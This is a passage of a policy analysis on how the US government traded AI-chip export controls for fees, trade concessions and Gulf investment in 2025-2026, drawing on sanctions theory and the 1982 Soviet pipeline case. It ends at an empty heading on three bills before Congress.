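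The 25 percent charge is not tied to the harm a sale might do to US security. Trump and Huang negotiated the rate, and the administration has not published any estimate of the harm. The rate is the same for a company on the Pentagon's list as for a university. The charge can also fall when Nvidia cuts its price, although the chip is just as useful to a military. The money goes to the Treasury like other customs duties, and nothing requires the government to spend it on finding smuggled chips or inspecting Chinese data centers.

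Charging a flat percentage is also a poor match for the risk, which grows with the total number of chips sold. A few million H200s could transform the balance between two countries, which a few thousand would barely affect. BIS's cap on volume limits that total directly, and would do so without any payment.

The 25 percent charge can reduce risk only by making Chinese companies buy fewer chips. If Nvidia passed it on in full, the price of an H200 would rise by a third. Before Trump announced the charge, the Institute for Progress calculated that the H200 offered about 16 percent more processing power per dollar than Huawei's 910C and 32 percent more memory bandwidth. The price increase would eliminate both advantages. Chinese companies might still buy H200s because they cannot get enough of Huawei's chips, but the higher price would work against the aim of keeping them as Nvidia's customers.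 If Nvidia absorbed the charge instead, China would get as many chips as it would without the charge. The government also earns more from the charge when more chips go to China, and a rate high enough to deter most sales would bring in little money.

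## When is trading away a control sound bargaining, and when does it defeat the control?

A government that restricts exports to change a rival's behavior has to be willing to lift the restriction once the rival complies, but a restriction meant to keep a technology from the rival protects the government only while it lasts. Washington justified its chip controls mainly by the need to keep the technology from China, then traded some of them as if they were meant to change China's behavior. Critics say this encouraged China to ask for more, companies to lobby, and allies to doubt American motives. There is some evidence that China asked for more, but very little about how companies and allies responded.

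### Coercion and denial

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". An army can block a road whatever the enemy wants. To make the enemy do something, it needs both a credible threat that refusing will bring pain and a credible assurance that complying will avoid it. An enemy who expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in.

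The same instrument can serve either purpose. In Schelling's example, a prison system meant to keep criminals out of mischief succeeds by locking many of them up, while one meant to frighten people into obeying the law succeeds when few have to go to prison.

The assurance is especially important with sanctions. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* points out that governments generally hold military force in reserve, whereas sanctions are often already in place and have to be lifted. A sanction that nobody can negotiate away is useless for bargaining, so the target has to believe that the government will lift it. In *How not to sanction*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner (2022) advises governments to find a way to commit themselves to lifting sanctions once they reach a deal, and to show that they can "take the win".

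Targets often doubt that complying will spare them punishment. Pauly's *When Do Threats Work?* cites estimates that American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, and argues that weak assurances are a neglected reason. A target that meets one demand may still be punished over another, or by a different opponent. South Africa's leaders saw little point in giving up their nuclear program in the 1980s because they expected the sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, add that power makes a country's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so.

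Denial does not require the target to agree to anything. Drezner's (2026) lecture *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions* contrasts it with financial coercion. A government that wants to coerce should make clear demands and cause as much economic pain as it can, while one that wants to deny makes no demands and needs a policy it can sustain for years. Allied cooperation helps coercion but is essential for denial, because the target will look for other suppliers. Drezner thinks denial is rarely possible, with a partial exception for goods that have a monopoly supplier, such as high-tech military equipment. The most advanced AI chips come close to that exception.

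The same sanctions can succeed at denial and fail at coercion, as they did in Iraq in the 1990s. The United Nations embargo kept Saddam Hussein from rebuilding his army and blocked materials for weapons of mass destruction, according to research that Drezner cites. But it did not make him cooperate openly with inspectors. Pauly reports that Iraqi leaders came to believe no amount of compliance would end the embargo. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

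Drezner first advises deciding at the outset whether to coerce or contain. American officials did not do this consistently in 2025. They treated the license requirement for chip-design software as leverage, and lifted it when China resumed licensing magnet exports. But they presented the license requirement for the H20 as a lasting way to deny China the chip, then said three months later that they had included it in a trade deal.

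The government can remove a company from the Entity List once it stops the conduct that got it listed, and that prospect gives the company a reason to reform. Removing the company in return for soybean purchases would give it no such reason.

### A control worth keeping and a sanction worth trading

Suppose the United States has two restrictions on a rival, and each would work for five years. One keeps the rival from getting a military technology. The other blocks ordinary goods to put pressure on the rival's government. The rival offers a concession worth $15 billion in exchange for lifting either one. The figures are invented and ignore interest.

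| | Ban on a military technology | Sanction on ordinary goods |
|---|---|---|
| Security benefit per year | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Lost profits for US exporters per year | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Value of keeping it for five years | $40 billion | Minus $5 billion |
| Value of the rival's concession | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Result of trading it | Loss of $25 billion | Gain of $20 billion |

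The sanction is worth trading because keeping it costs the United States money. But the rival also has to believe that the United States will lift it. Suppose the sanction costs the rival $10 billion a year, or $50 billion in all, and the concession costs it $15 billion. If the rival is sure of relief, it gains $35 billion by conceding. If it sees only a one in five chance of relief, it expects to save $10 billion, which is less than the concession costs, so it refuses.

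The ban on military technology would be worth trading for a more valuable concession. Drezner's lecture quotes the political scientist David Baldwin, who wrote that for a statesman "only the relative utility of policy instruments matters". A government should compare the ban with what it could get in return, however important the ban sounds. If a magnet shortage would cost American industry $60 billion over the same five years, and giving up the ban would end the shortage permanently, the trade would be worth $20 billion to the United States.

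A temporary truce is a worse deal because China can stop licensing magnet exports again when the truce ends, but the United States cannot take back chips already shipped.

A ban also loses value as the rival develops substitutes. In the example, a ban with only one year of useful life left is worth $8 billion, so a $15 billion offer looks attractive, though the rival would probably also offer less by then. Trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues in CSIS's *Export Controls* that the chip controls have themselves pushed China to pursue self-sufficiency faster, which would shorten the controls' useful life.

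Washington also cannot get much in return for easing a control on something the rival does not want. Howell notes that in January 2026, as the United States was opening the way for H200 sales, Chinese customs officials told agents that the chips were "not permitted" to enter. If Beijing prefers to keep most H200s out, Washington loses little security by allowing the sales, but it should not expect a large concession in return.

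### Reagan and the Soviet pipeline

American presidents traded export restrictions long before 2018. In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law and outlawed the Solidarity trade union. President Ronald Reagan blamed Moscow and embargoed selected oil and gas equipment, which affected a pipeline the Soviet Union was building to sell gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the embargo to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licenses. After allied governments objected, his administration stepped up talks on a common allied policy on trade with the Soviet Union, which Reagan had been seeking since July 1981.

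When the administration weighed the exchange at a National Security Council meeting on November 9, 1982, Reagan asked whether the agreement that Secretary of State George Shultz had worked out with the allies was better than the sanctions. Shultz thought it was a good agreement. He said the sanctions had caused the pipeline some delay and difficulty, but the Soviets would eventually finish it, and the sanctions would look like a failure if they were still in place by then (National Security Council, 1982).

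Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige argued that the sanctions were at their most effective and would weaken within a couple of years, as companies and countries found ways around them. He also worried that American companies were losing business to European ones. General Electric, for example, could not compete for turbine rotor contracts that the French company Alsthom-Atlantique might win.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that, apart from a promise about gas contracts, the allies were offering "an agreement to consider an agreement". He proposed suspending the June measures but keeping the December ones until the allies made concrete commitments. Baldrige replied that he did not see how restricting American companies would give Washington leverage over European governments.

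Reagan lifted both sets of measures. In his November 13 radio address (Reagan Library, 1982), he said the allies had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives. He said they would also strengthen controls on strategic goods and work to align their export credit policies. When reporters asked that day whether he had "caved in" to the Europeans, he answered that the sanctions had "served their purpose" (Reagan Library, 1982).

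This resembles later deals in some ways. American exporters wanted relief, and officials tried to present the two sides of the exchange as separate in public. In a letter published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (1982), Reagan told the British prime minister that the sanctions were a "separate decision". But Shultz had told the council that the allies' final approval depended on changes to the sanctions.

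The embargo had not coerced the Soviet Union. Weinberger told the meeting that the situation in Poland was getting even worse. Moscow conceded nothing in return for the lifting of the embargo. Reagan's sanctions on Poland itself fit Schelling's model better. He kept them until 1987, after the Polish government had ended martial law and freed many Solidarity activists. The Los Angeles Times' *New Deal for Poland* said the wish to escape the sanctions might have contributed to those changes.

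The pipeline deal differed from the chip deals mainly in what Washington received. Reagan gave up one restriction on the Soviet Union in return for promises of others from allies whose cooperation he needed. In 2025 Washington eased restrictions on China in return for goods and money from China itself or from companies that wanted to sell there. Reagan's advisers also debated written options before he announced anything, whereas in 2018 and 2025 Trump announced his decisions before the responsible officials had worked out the details.

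### China's further demands

Selling one control can also reduce the value of others. Suppose the rival in the example raised its offer for the military ban to $45 billion, which is $5 billion more than the ban is worth. If the sale weakened the United States' other controls, cutting their value from $100 billion to $90 billion, the country would end up $5 billion worse off. Critics of the chip deals make several arguments of this kind. The first is that a buyer who succeeds once will ask for more concessions.

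In August 2025, less than four weeks after Nvidia said it would get licenses for the H20, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted the US to loosen controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal (Daily Sabah, *China wants US to ease AI chip-export controls for trade deal*). An insider quoted in Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* said that relaxing these controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC".

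The timing fits the critics' prediction, as do Xi's earlier requests for relief for ZTE in 2018 and then Huawei in 2019. But China had good reason to want the memory regardless of what happened to the H20, because the shortage was holding back its own chip production. Washington is not known to have agreed, and such demands do little harm if it can refuse them.

US officials also raised expectations of further deals. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Trump had floated sales of a weaker Blackwell chip and that Bessent asked of the 15 percent charge, "why not expand it?"

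China's behavior in 2026 fits the prediction less well. When offered the H200, China blocked most imports of the chip. Ryan Hass, a former adviser to Barack Obama on China, said before the Shenzhen summit that Beijing wanted to "prolong this fragile stability" for as long as it could, according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026). This suggests that Beijing is more interested in preventing new controls than in making concessions to remove every existing one.

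### Lobbying and compliance

If a president will sell permission to export, a company may do better by winning the president's favor than by satisfying BIS. At Nvidia's company-wide profit margin, for example, a quarter's H200 sales would have earned it about $1.1 billion after the 25 percent charge. An effort that raised the chance of such a quarter by one percentage point would be worth about $11 million.

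Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sought access to the Chinese market and negotiated the rates with Trump in person. The Business Times describes him as perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington of selling AI hardware to China. It expected American technology executives to press for more leniency at the Shenzhen summit, even though Huang had resigned days before.

But companies lobby against strict controls whether or not the government charges for relief. IGCC, a University of California research institute that studies global conflict, attributes the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule to industry lobbying, and nobody had to pay the government for that repeal. A published price might reduce lobbying if every company could get a license on the same terms, but Trump set the rates for the chip deals in private talks and could change them.

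The claim that companies lobby instead of complying is so far only an assertion, since no known figures show chip companies moving money from compliance to lobbying. ZTE's negotiated settlement increased compliance by putting monitors chosen by BIS inside the company. But according to Drezner's lecture, good-faith compliance is generally hard to secure because companies have mixed motives when a government asks them to give up sales for years. A company that expects the rules to change soon also has less reason to invest in following them.

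### Allies that make the equipment

Losing the allies' confidence would damage a policy of denial more than one of coercion. The United States can restrict Nvidia's chips without its allies' help, but China could eventually make its own advanced chips if it could buy the right machines. The most advanced of these, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, come from the Netherlands. Japan and South Korea also supply important equipment and parts.

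Janet Egan, a CNAS researcher and former Australian official, said on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues, 2025) that Washington had asked its partners to accept losses for their own companies in the name of security, and was now selling chips to China and taking a share of the revenue. She expected governments to ask whether the United States would stand by them if they took costly steps against China.

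But there is little evidence that Egan's prediction has come true. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government is known to have cited the chip deals as a reason to relax its own equipment controls. They might keep any doubts private, and they have their own security reasons for restricting sales.

The best evidence that allies doubt Washington is still from 2019, when Senators Rubio and Warner reported European fears that it would soften its position on Huawei for a trade deal. A government that had paid more or waited longer for 5G equipment in order to exclude Huawei would have done so for nothing if Washington then settled with the company.

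Washington's partners may also object to being left out. In 1982 European companies risked losing American technology under sanctions their governments had opposed, and Reagan ended the dispute by negotiating with those governments. The chip deals of 2025 and 2026 included no comparable promises from the countries that make chipmaking equipment.

### New controls as opening bids

Once a government has traded away some controls, its rival may treat each new one as the start of a negotiation. Three weeks after the Huawei listing, *US Blacklist on Huawei* (2019), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, already argued that Trump seemed to be using the listing as leverage in the trade talks. It cited the timing and Trump's remark that Huawei might be part of a deal.

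In August 2025 Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Gordon that the H20 deal suggested "political whim and personalist politics" now decided what the United States restricted. She said those decisions should rest on careful calculations about Chinese military power. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, was more hopeful and expected resistance from Congress, the media and the bureaucracy to discourage any further weakening of the controls. Less than four months later, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

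Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Chinese officials saw divisions within the Trump administration as a driver of the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). She thought Xi's team now had to "negotiate night and day" with friendly members of Trump's team before the December summit in Miami. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) also describes an administration divided over how far to restrict China's access to technology.

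If Garcia Herrero is right, Beijing may think that Washington issued the rule to trade it away, or that some officials wanted the rule and the president can be persuaded to overrule them. Either belief would lead China to bargain before it adapted. But this is one economist's interpretation, and no Chinese official is known to have called the rule an opening bid. In public, China complained that the rule ran counter to the two countries' "common understandings", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026).

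That complaint shows the problem from China's side, since it suspended its own restrictions and then faced a new American one. By Pauly's reasoning, a target treated this way will doubt that further concessions would bring lasting relief, especially when it has to deal with a president, several departments and Congress. Washington has made its controls look negotiable, which makes them less effective at denying China technology. They are also less effective at winning concessions, because Washington's promises of relief still don't look dependable.

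### Agreements that rely on chip controls

The same problem would affect any agreement that used chip controls to enforce limits on AI training. Countries would probably need to trust that they could keep buying chips if they kept to the limits, and to believe that they could not regain access through payments or trade concessions if they broke them.

Suppose a country expects to gain $100 billion from a training run that an agreement forbids, and would lose $300 billion if other countries permanently cut it off from advanced chips. If it is sure the cutoff would last, it should keep to the limits. But if it sees only a one in four chance of the cutoff lasting, because it expects to trade minerals or money for renewed access, its expected loss is $75 billion, which is less than the gain from breaking the agreement. The other members would have less reason to accept limits if they expected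 violators to regain access this way.

The government that controls the chips would therefore have to bind itself and its successors not to sell exemptions. American experience with Iran shows how hard that is. Pauly describes how the Obama administration shaped domestic legislation to limit Congress's role in lifting sanctions, which helped persuade Iran to accept restrictions on its nuclear program in 2015. Three years later, under a new president, the United States withdrew from the deal.

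## Has permission to export AI chips been exchanged for investment or ownership elsewhere?

The clearest case is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which promised to match its own AI projects with investment in US data centers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, reportedly after pressing the UAE to act on its promises. In July 2026 BIS dropped the license requirement for G42 and the UAE government. Saudi Arabia received a similar approval in 2025, but there is less evidence that it depended on investment. The administration considered a general rule tying large chip exports to investment in US data centers, but is not known to have issued one. It took a stake in Intel, and Trump has talked about taking one in Nvidia, though neither is known to involve an export license.

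### The end of the worldwide rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers and limited the number of advanced chips many of them could buy. Trump's officials abandoned it on May 13, 2025, two days before Trump and the UAE's president announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. BIS promised a replacement, but on July 14, 2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

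Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains that older Biden-era rules still required US licenses for all sales of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. No general rule set the terms, so each government had to negotiate its own, and Washington could ask each for something different.

### What the Gulf states were promised, and what arrived

The Abu Dhabi campus was to cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of capacity, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center. G42 would build the campus and run it with American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the computing power as reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The two governments also agreed to strengthen checks on who was using it.

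The UAE could reportedly buy up to 500,000 chips a year until 2027. About a fifth would go to G42 and much of the rest to American companies' data centers in the region, according to PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The first licenses, in autumn 2025, included no chips for G42.

On November 19, 2025, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department approved the export of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each to G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. The GB300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government does not let it sell to China. Just Security calculates that 35,000 GB300s would fill a 100-megawatt data center. At that rate, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus would need about 350,000 chips, and the whole campus 1.75 million.

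| | G42 (UAE) | Humain (Saudi Arabia) |
|---|---|---|
| Sought or announced | 100,000 chips a year | 600,000 chips over three years |
| Approved in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 | Up to 35,000 |
| Known deliveries | A "first batch" of unknown size by July 2026 | Some chips in December 2025 |
| License needed in late 2026 | No, until April 6, 2027 | Yes |

Disagreements within the US government and the war with Iran both delayed the chips. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, and Amazon's servers there were still offline in July, according to Just Security. Just Security also found that a six-month delay, slightly higher building costs and war insurance would make a data center in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States. Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the UAE has since decided to replace the single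 campus with smaller, hardened sites.

In late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts were still "expected to operate in 2026", according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, Humain added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia that month, but 50 of those were for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

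### Did investment buy the licenses?

The UAE has pledged to invest about $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Middle East Eye points out that such loose pledges are hard to track. The UAE's promise to match its AI spending at home with investment in the United States is more specific. If it spent $30 billion on data centers in Abu Dhabi, a dollar-for-dollar match would require it to invest another $30 billion in the United States, about 2 percent of the larger pledge.

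There is good evidence that American officials linked this money to the chips. According to Just Security, Commerce reportedly approved the November 2025 sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its pledges. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (July 2026) announced license-free chips for the UAE and added in the next sentence that the country had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments.

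But BIS did not write an investment requirement into the rule. If the UAE falls behind on its promises, the rule would still allow the chip exports unless BIS changed it.

The reports describe Saudi investment pledges and chip approvals, but not pressure to deliver one before the other. Talks with Saudi Arabia moved more slowly, partly because some US officials worried that China would gain access to the technology.

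### License-free chips for the UAE

BIS's rule of July 10, 2026, gave the UAE a status that no other country in the Middle East has, including Israel, as Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) noted. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who may now receive advanced chips there without a license:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces;
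- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

According to Eastland and King in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*, BIS set no limit on the number of chips. The agency also promised to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund.

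Some of the reasons BIS gave concern the risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorized users. The UAE has built up its own export controls, and BIS has an officer in the country who works with local authorities. Other reasons are unrelated to that risk, including the UAE's help in the war against Iran, its trade with the United States, and Emirati investment there, which BIS valued at over $1 trillion. Rewarding a military partner does fit the foreign policy purposes that Congress wrote into ECRA.

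Other companies can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which help review ordinary license applications, have no formal role.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must either become American companies by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define what becoming an American company means. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

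### Which conditions protect the chips?

The Gulf agreements mix security conditions with economic ones.

| Condition or promise | Effect on the risk of diversion or misuse |
|---|---|
| Checks on who uses the computing power | Reduces it, if operators carry them out |
| Most chips go to American cloud companies | Reduces it, because Washington can more easily hold the operators to account |
| Security and reporting requirements in the 2025 licenses | Reduced it, but the July 2026 rule does not impose them on approved buyers |
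| G42 becomes an American company | Could reduce it, depending on who controls the company |
| Matching investment in US data centers | Little or none; the return is mainly economic |

The 2025 approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). BIS enforced conditions like these through its licenses. Just Security argued that by dropping the license requirement, BIS also gave up its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers in the UAE.

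BIS restored part of that protection with its November 2026 rule on remote access. The July rule kept such restrictions in force for approved buyers, so G42 should need a license to serve large Chinese customers. But smaller customers fall below the remote-access rule's threshold, and BIS receives less information about license-free shipments than it could require under a license.

Emirati investment might help security in two ways. First, Washington could threaten billions of dollars of investment in American data centers if the UAE broke its promises to keep the chips from China, although no published term links the investment to those promises. Second, the money could help the United States preserve its lead in computing power, which was one aim of the original controls. However, American companies were short of chips in 2026, and building data centers does not increase the supply.

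G42 had earlier reportedly agreed with the US government to stop working with China in return for advanced chips, while it was preparing a deal with Microsoft, according to ServerNews. That condition addressed the reason for restricting G42, which had past ties to Huawei. By contrast, Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in July 2026 and no visible concessions on the country's relations with China.

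### Is spreading American technology a security aim?

The administration argues that these exports serve security in their own right. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in its November 2025 statement that the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance". *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy". A July 2025 executive order also created a program to sell complete packages of American AI abroad.

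On this view, governments and companies that build on American chips will keep buying American software and services, and Washington will have more influence over how they use AI. The campus would let American cloud companies serve the almost half of the world's population that lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE. If Washington refused to allow the exports, the Gulf states could turn to China. Huawei had already tried to sell its AI chips to the UAE, ServerNews reports. Andrew Feldman, the head of the American chipmaker Cerebras, defended the July rule as a way to keep countries that "support our values" within the American technology ecosystem. He had a commercial interest, since G42 was seeking to buy Cerebras's chips.

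The argument is stronger for the UAE than for China. The UAE is a US military partner, and American companies were supposed to run much of the campus. But Chris McGuire, the former US official who also criticized the H200 sales, warned that the UAE would become "a backdoor for China". He also expected the sales to worsen the chip shortage in the United States. The war has added another objection, since chips in the Gulf are within range of Iranian missiles.

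Even if the administration is right that spreading American technology serves American security, that does not justify asking for investment in return, because holding back licenses until the UAE invests would delay the exports. The investment makes more sense as compensation for a risk, or simply as the price of something the UAE wanted.

### The Trump family's business with Emirati investors

Before the November 2025 approvals, the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, according to Just Security. It adds that the company gave Trump's family financial ties to G42's royal owner.

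Trump's financial disclosure supports part of this account. He reported $263 million from the sale of a stake in the company, World Liberty Financial, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by ServerNews. The sale was one of his largest sources of income in 2025. The figure does not show how much came from Emirati buyers.

These records show that Trump profited from a company in which Emirati investors bought a large share. No known public document shows that he or his officials approved chip exports in return. Washington had other reasons to favor the UAE, including its support in the war, and most of the chips G42 wanted were still held up months after the investment. But the administration negotiated the 2025 deal largely in private, so it is hard for outsiders to rule out favoritism.

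### No general investment rule

The 2026 proposals to tie large chip exports to investment in US data centers would have extended the UAE's bargain to other countries. BIS could have adopted them in November 2026, when it formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but Morrison Foerster's list of the changes includes no investment condition. Even BIS's exemption for American companies in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries depends on who controls the chips, not on how much the buyer invests.

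A published rule might have been fairer than private deals, because every buyer would have known the terms. But if the rule had based the required investment on the number of chips, a country with strict export enforcement would have had to invest as much as one with lax enforcement for the same number of chips. Close allies would also have had to invest to get access.

The administration can still seek investment one country at a time. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to serve as the template if Washington offers similar treatment to other partners. Some companies may invest without a formal requirement. In August 2026 the Abu Dhabi company Aleria announced an expansion with 16,000 Nvidia chips and a new AI data center in the United States, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). Aleria was not on BIS's July list, but there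 is no evidence that its access to chips depended on the US data center.

### Shares in Intel and perhaps Nvidia

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9 percent stake in the American chipmaker Intel. Trump said he had asked its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, for 10 percent. He told reporters that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion, according to WBHM's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says*.

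The US government used grant money, not an export license, as leverage to obtain its stake in Intel. Congress had approved grants for Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, and the company had not expected to give up shares for them. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that board papers released in a shareholder lawsuit describe a Commerce Department lawyer warning Intel not to think "that this is a negotiation". The stake may help keep chip manufacturing in the United States, but it does not affect who can buy Intel's chips abroad.

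By December 2026, the government had stakes in 41 companies (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, 2026). Trump told the New York Post on November 24 that he had thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia and that it was "probably not too late". A week later, unnamed White House officials told Semafor that people should take his interest seriously. Trump had not yet raised the idea with Nvidia, and there were no details about the stake's size or how the government would pay for it (Faisal, *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports*, 2026).

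Nobody has reported that the administration offered Nvidia export licenses in return for shares. But Nvidia needs licenses from the administration, so it might find a request for shares hard to refuse. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* had already speculated that export controls on the AI company Anthropic could become a step toward public ownership.

A stake in Nvidia would give the government a financial interest in a company that BIS regulates, and it would not make diversion less likely. But that interest would be less tied to China than the 25 percent charge, because a shareholder benefits from Nvidia's sales anywhere, while the charge raises money only on chips bound for China. As long as American customers will buy every chip Nvidia can make, a government that owns shares gains little by allowing more chips to go to China.

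## What made the controls easy to trade, and what could stop it?

ECRA lets officials tighten a control quickly and quietly, as they may need to when a dangerous shipment is about to leave. A president can loosen a control the same way, but speed and secrecy have much less security value in that case. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defense bill, but Congress had not yet held a final vote. The three bills would bar some chip sales to China, delay others, track chips abroad and restrict chipmaking equipment. None of their published or reported terms would ban payments or trade-offs.

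### Quick to tighten, just as quick to loosen

The H200 decision shows how much ECRA leaves to the president. Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its policy to match five weeks later, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) had reported that the National Security Council and other bodies that used to shape export policy had lost much of their technical expertise, leaving policy "at the whim of the president".

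The executive branch needs some discretion because chips change faster than statutes. In 2023, BIS was able to restrict exports of the A800 without waiting for Congress. But the same authority lets a president decide matters that have nothing to do with technology, such as whether a company should pay for a license.

BIS imposed the H20 and MI308 requirements by private letter in April 2025, and the public learned of them from the companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Export Compliance Daily reported. Letters serve a security need because BIS can use one to stop a shipment before the buyer learns of the requirement. Withdrawing a requirement is rarely so urgent, and no security emergency required H20 sales to resume in the summer of 2025.

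Officials also have to justify refusing a license more fully than lifting a restriction. A department that wants to refuse a license must give reasons and cite the law, but ECRA does not require the president to explain why a danger has passed. When officials reversed the H20 restriction, lawmakers asked for clarity. Bessent said the restriction had been a bargaining tool in the trade talks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). His explanation did not address the original concern about Chinese supercomputers. A full explanation could expose intelligence sources, but BIS could put the sensitive parts in a classified annex.

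ECRA keeps license applications and decisions confidential. This protects companies' prices, customers and designs, and sometimes what the government knows about a buyer. It also meant the public didn't learn until November 2026 how many H200s BIS had approved by May.

Requests under the Freedom of Information Act are a slow way around this secrecy. The law firm Husch Blackwell, which represents the Chinese memory chipmaker YMTC, asked in September 2023 for the proposal that got its client added to the Entity List. BIS found 553 pages and at first withheld them all. In October 2025 a federal judge ruled that the bureau had not adequately justified its secrecy, WorldECR (2025) reported.

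The April 2025 letters had no expiry date, but adding one would probably not have helped. A rival could wait for the control to lapse or bargain over its renewal, as China has bargained over the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Having no end date is useful for a control meant to deny a technology over many years.

The executive branch can ease a control without approval from Congress. To block the change, Congress must pass a law, which the president can veto. In 2018 it failed to pass one to block the easing of restrictions on ZTE.

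### What Congress has found out

Under ECRA, BIS must give license records to the relevant congressional committees if the chairman or senior minority member asks. A committee may publish confidential records only if the full committee decides that keeping them secret is contrary to the national interest.

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used ECRA to publish records of Nvidia's and AMD's license applications for China. The committee called it the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history. Its announcement refers to Mast's own authority and does not mention a committee vote.

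The records showed which Chinese companies BIS had approved and how many chips each could buy. Before that, the Commerce Department could call its conditions strict, and outsiders couldn't check who had met them. But the disclosure came about six months after the last approvals it covered, and in the middle of a scandal over Nvidia. Without a scandal, a chairman from the president's party might leave such records sealed. Publishing each country's total of approved chips after a few months' delay would give the public some of the same information without naming customers.

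The House committees have also interviewed Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. These interviews produced the accounts of how Trump set the 25 percent rate and how Chinese companies came to edit draft security conditions.

The Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls in that chamber, has been slower to get answers from the administration. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked Huang and Lutnick to appear on December 3 and threatened subpoenas, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick and Huang to testify*. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huang testified that day and acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Faisal's outlet, Paktechstan, also reported a Senate vote to subpoena Lutnick if he skips a hearing on December 17.

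The inquiries have therefore yielded more information from the seller than from the government. They are not known to have obtained any analysis showing that the H20 or H200 had become less dangerous before Trump allowed the sales, or any record of what the companies paid. The senior Democrats on the two tax-writing committees have not announced any findings from the investigation that Law360 reported.

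### The three bills

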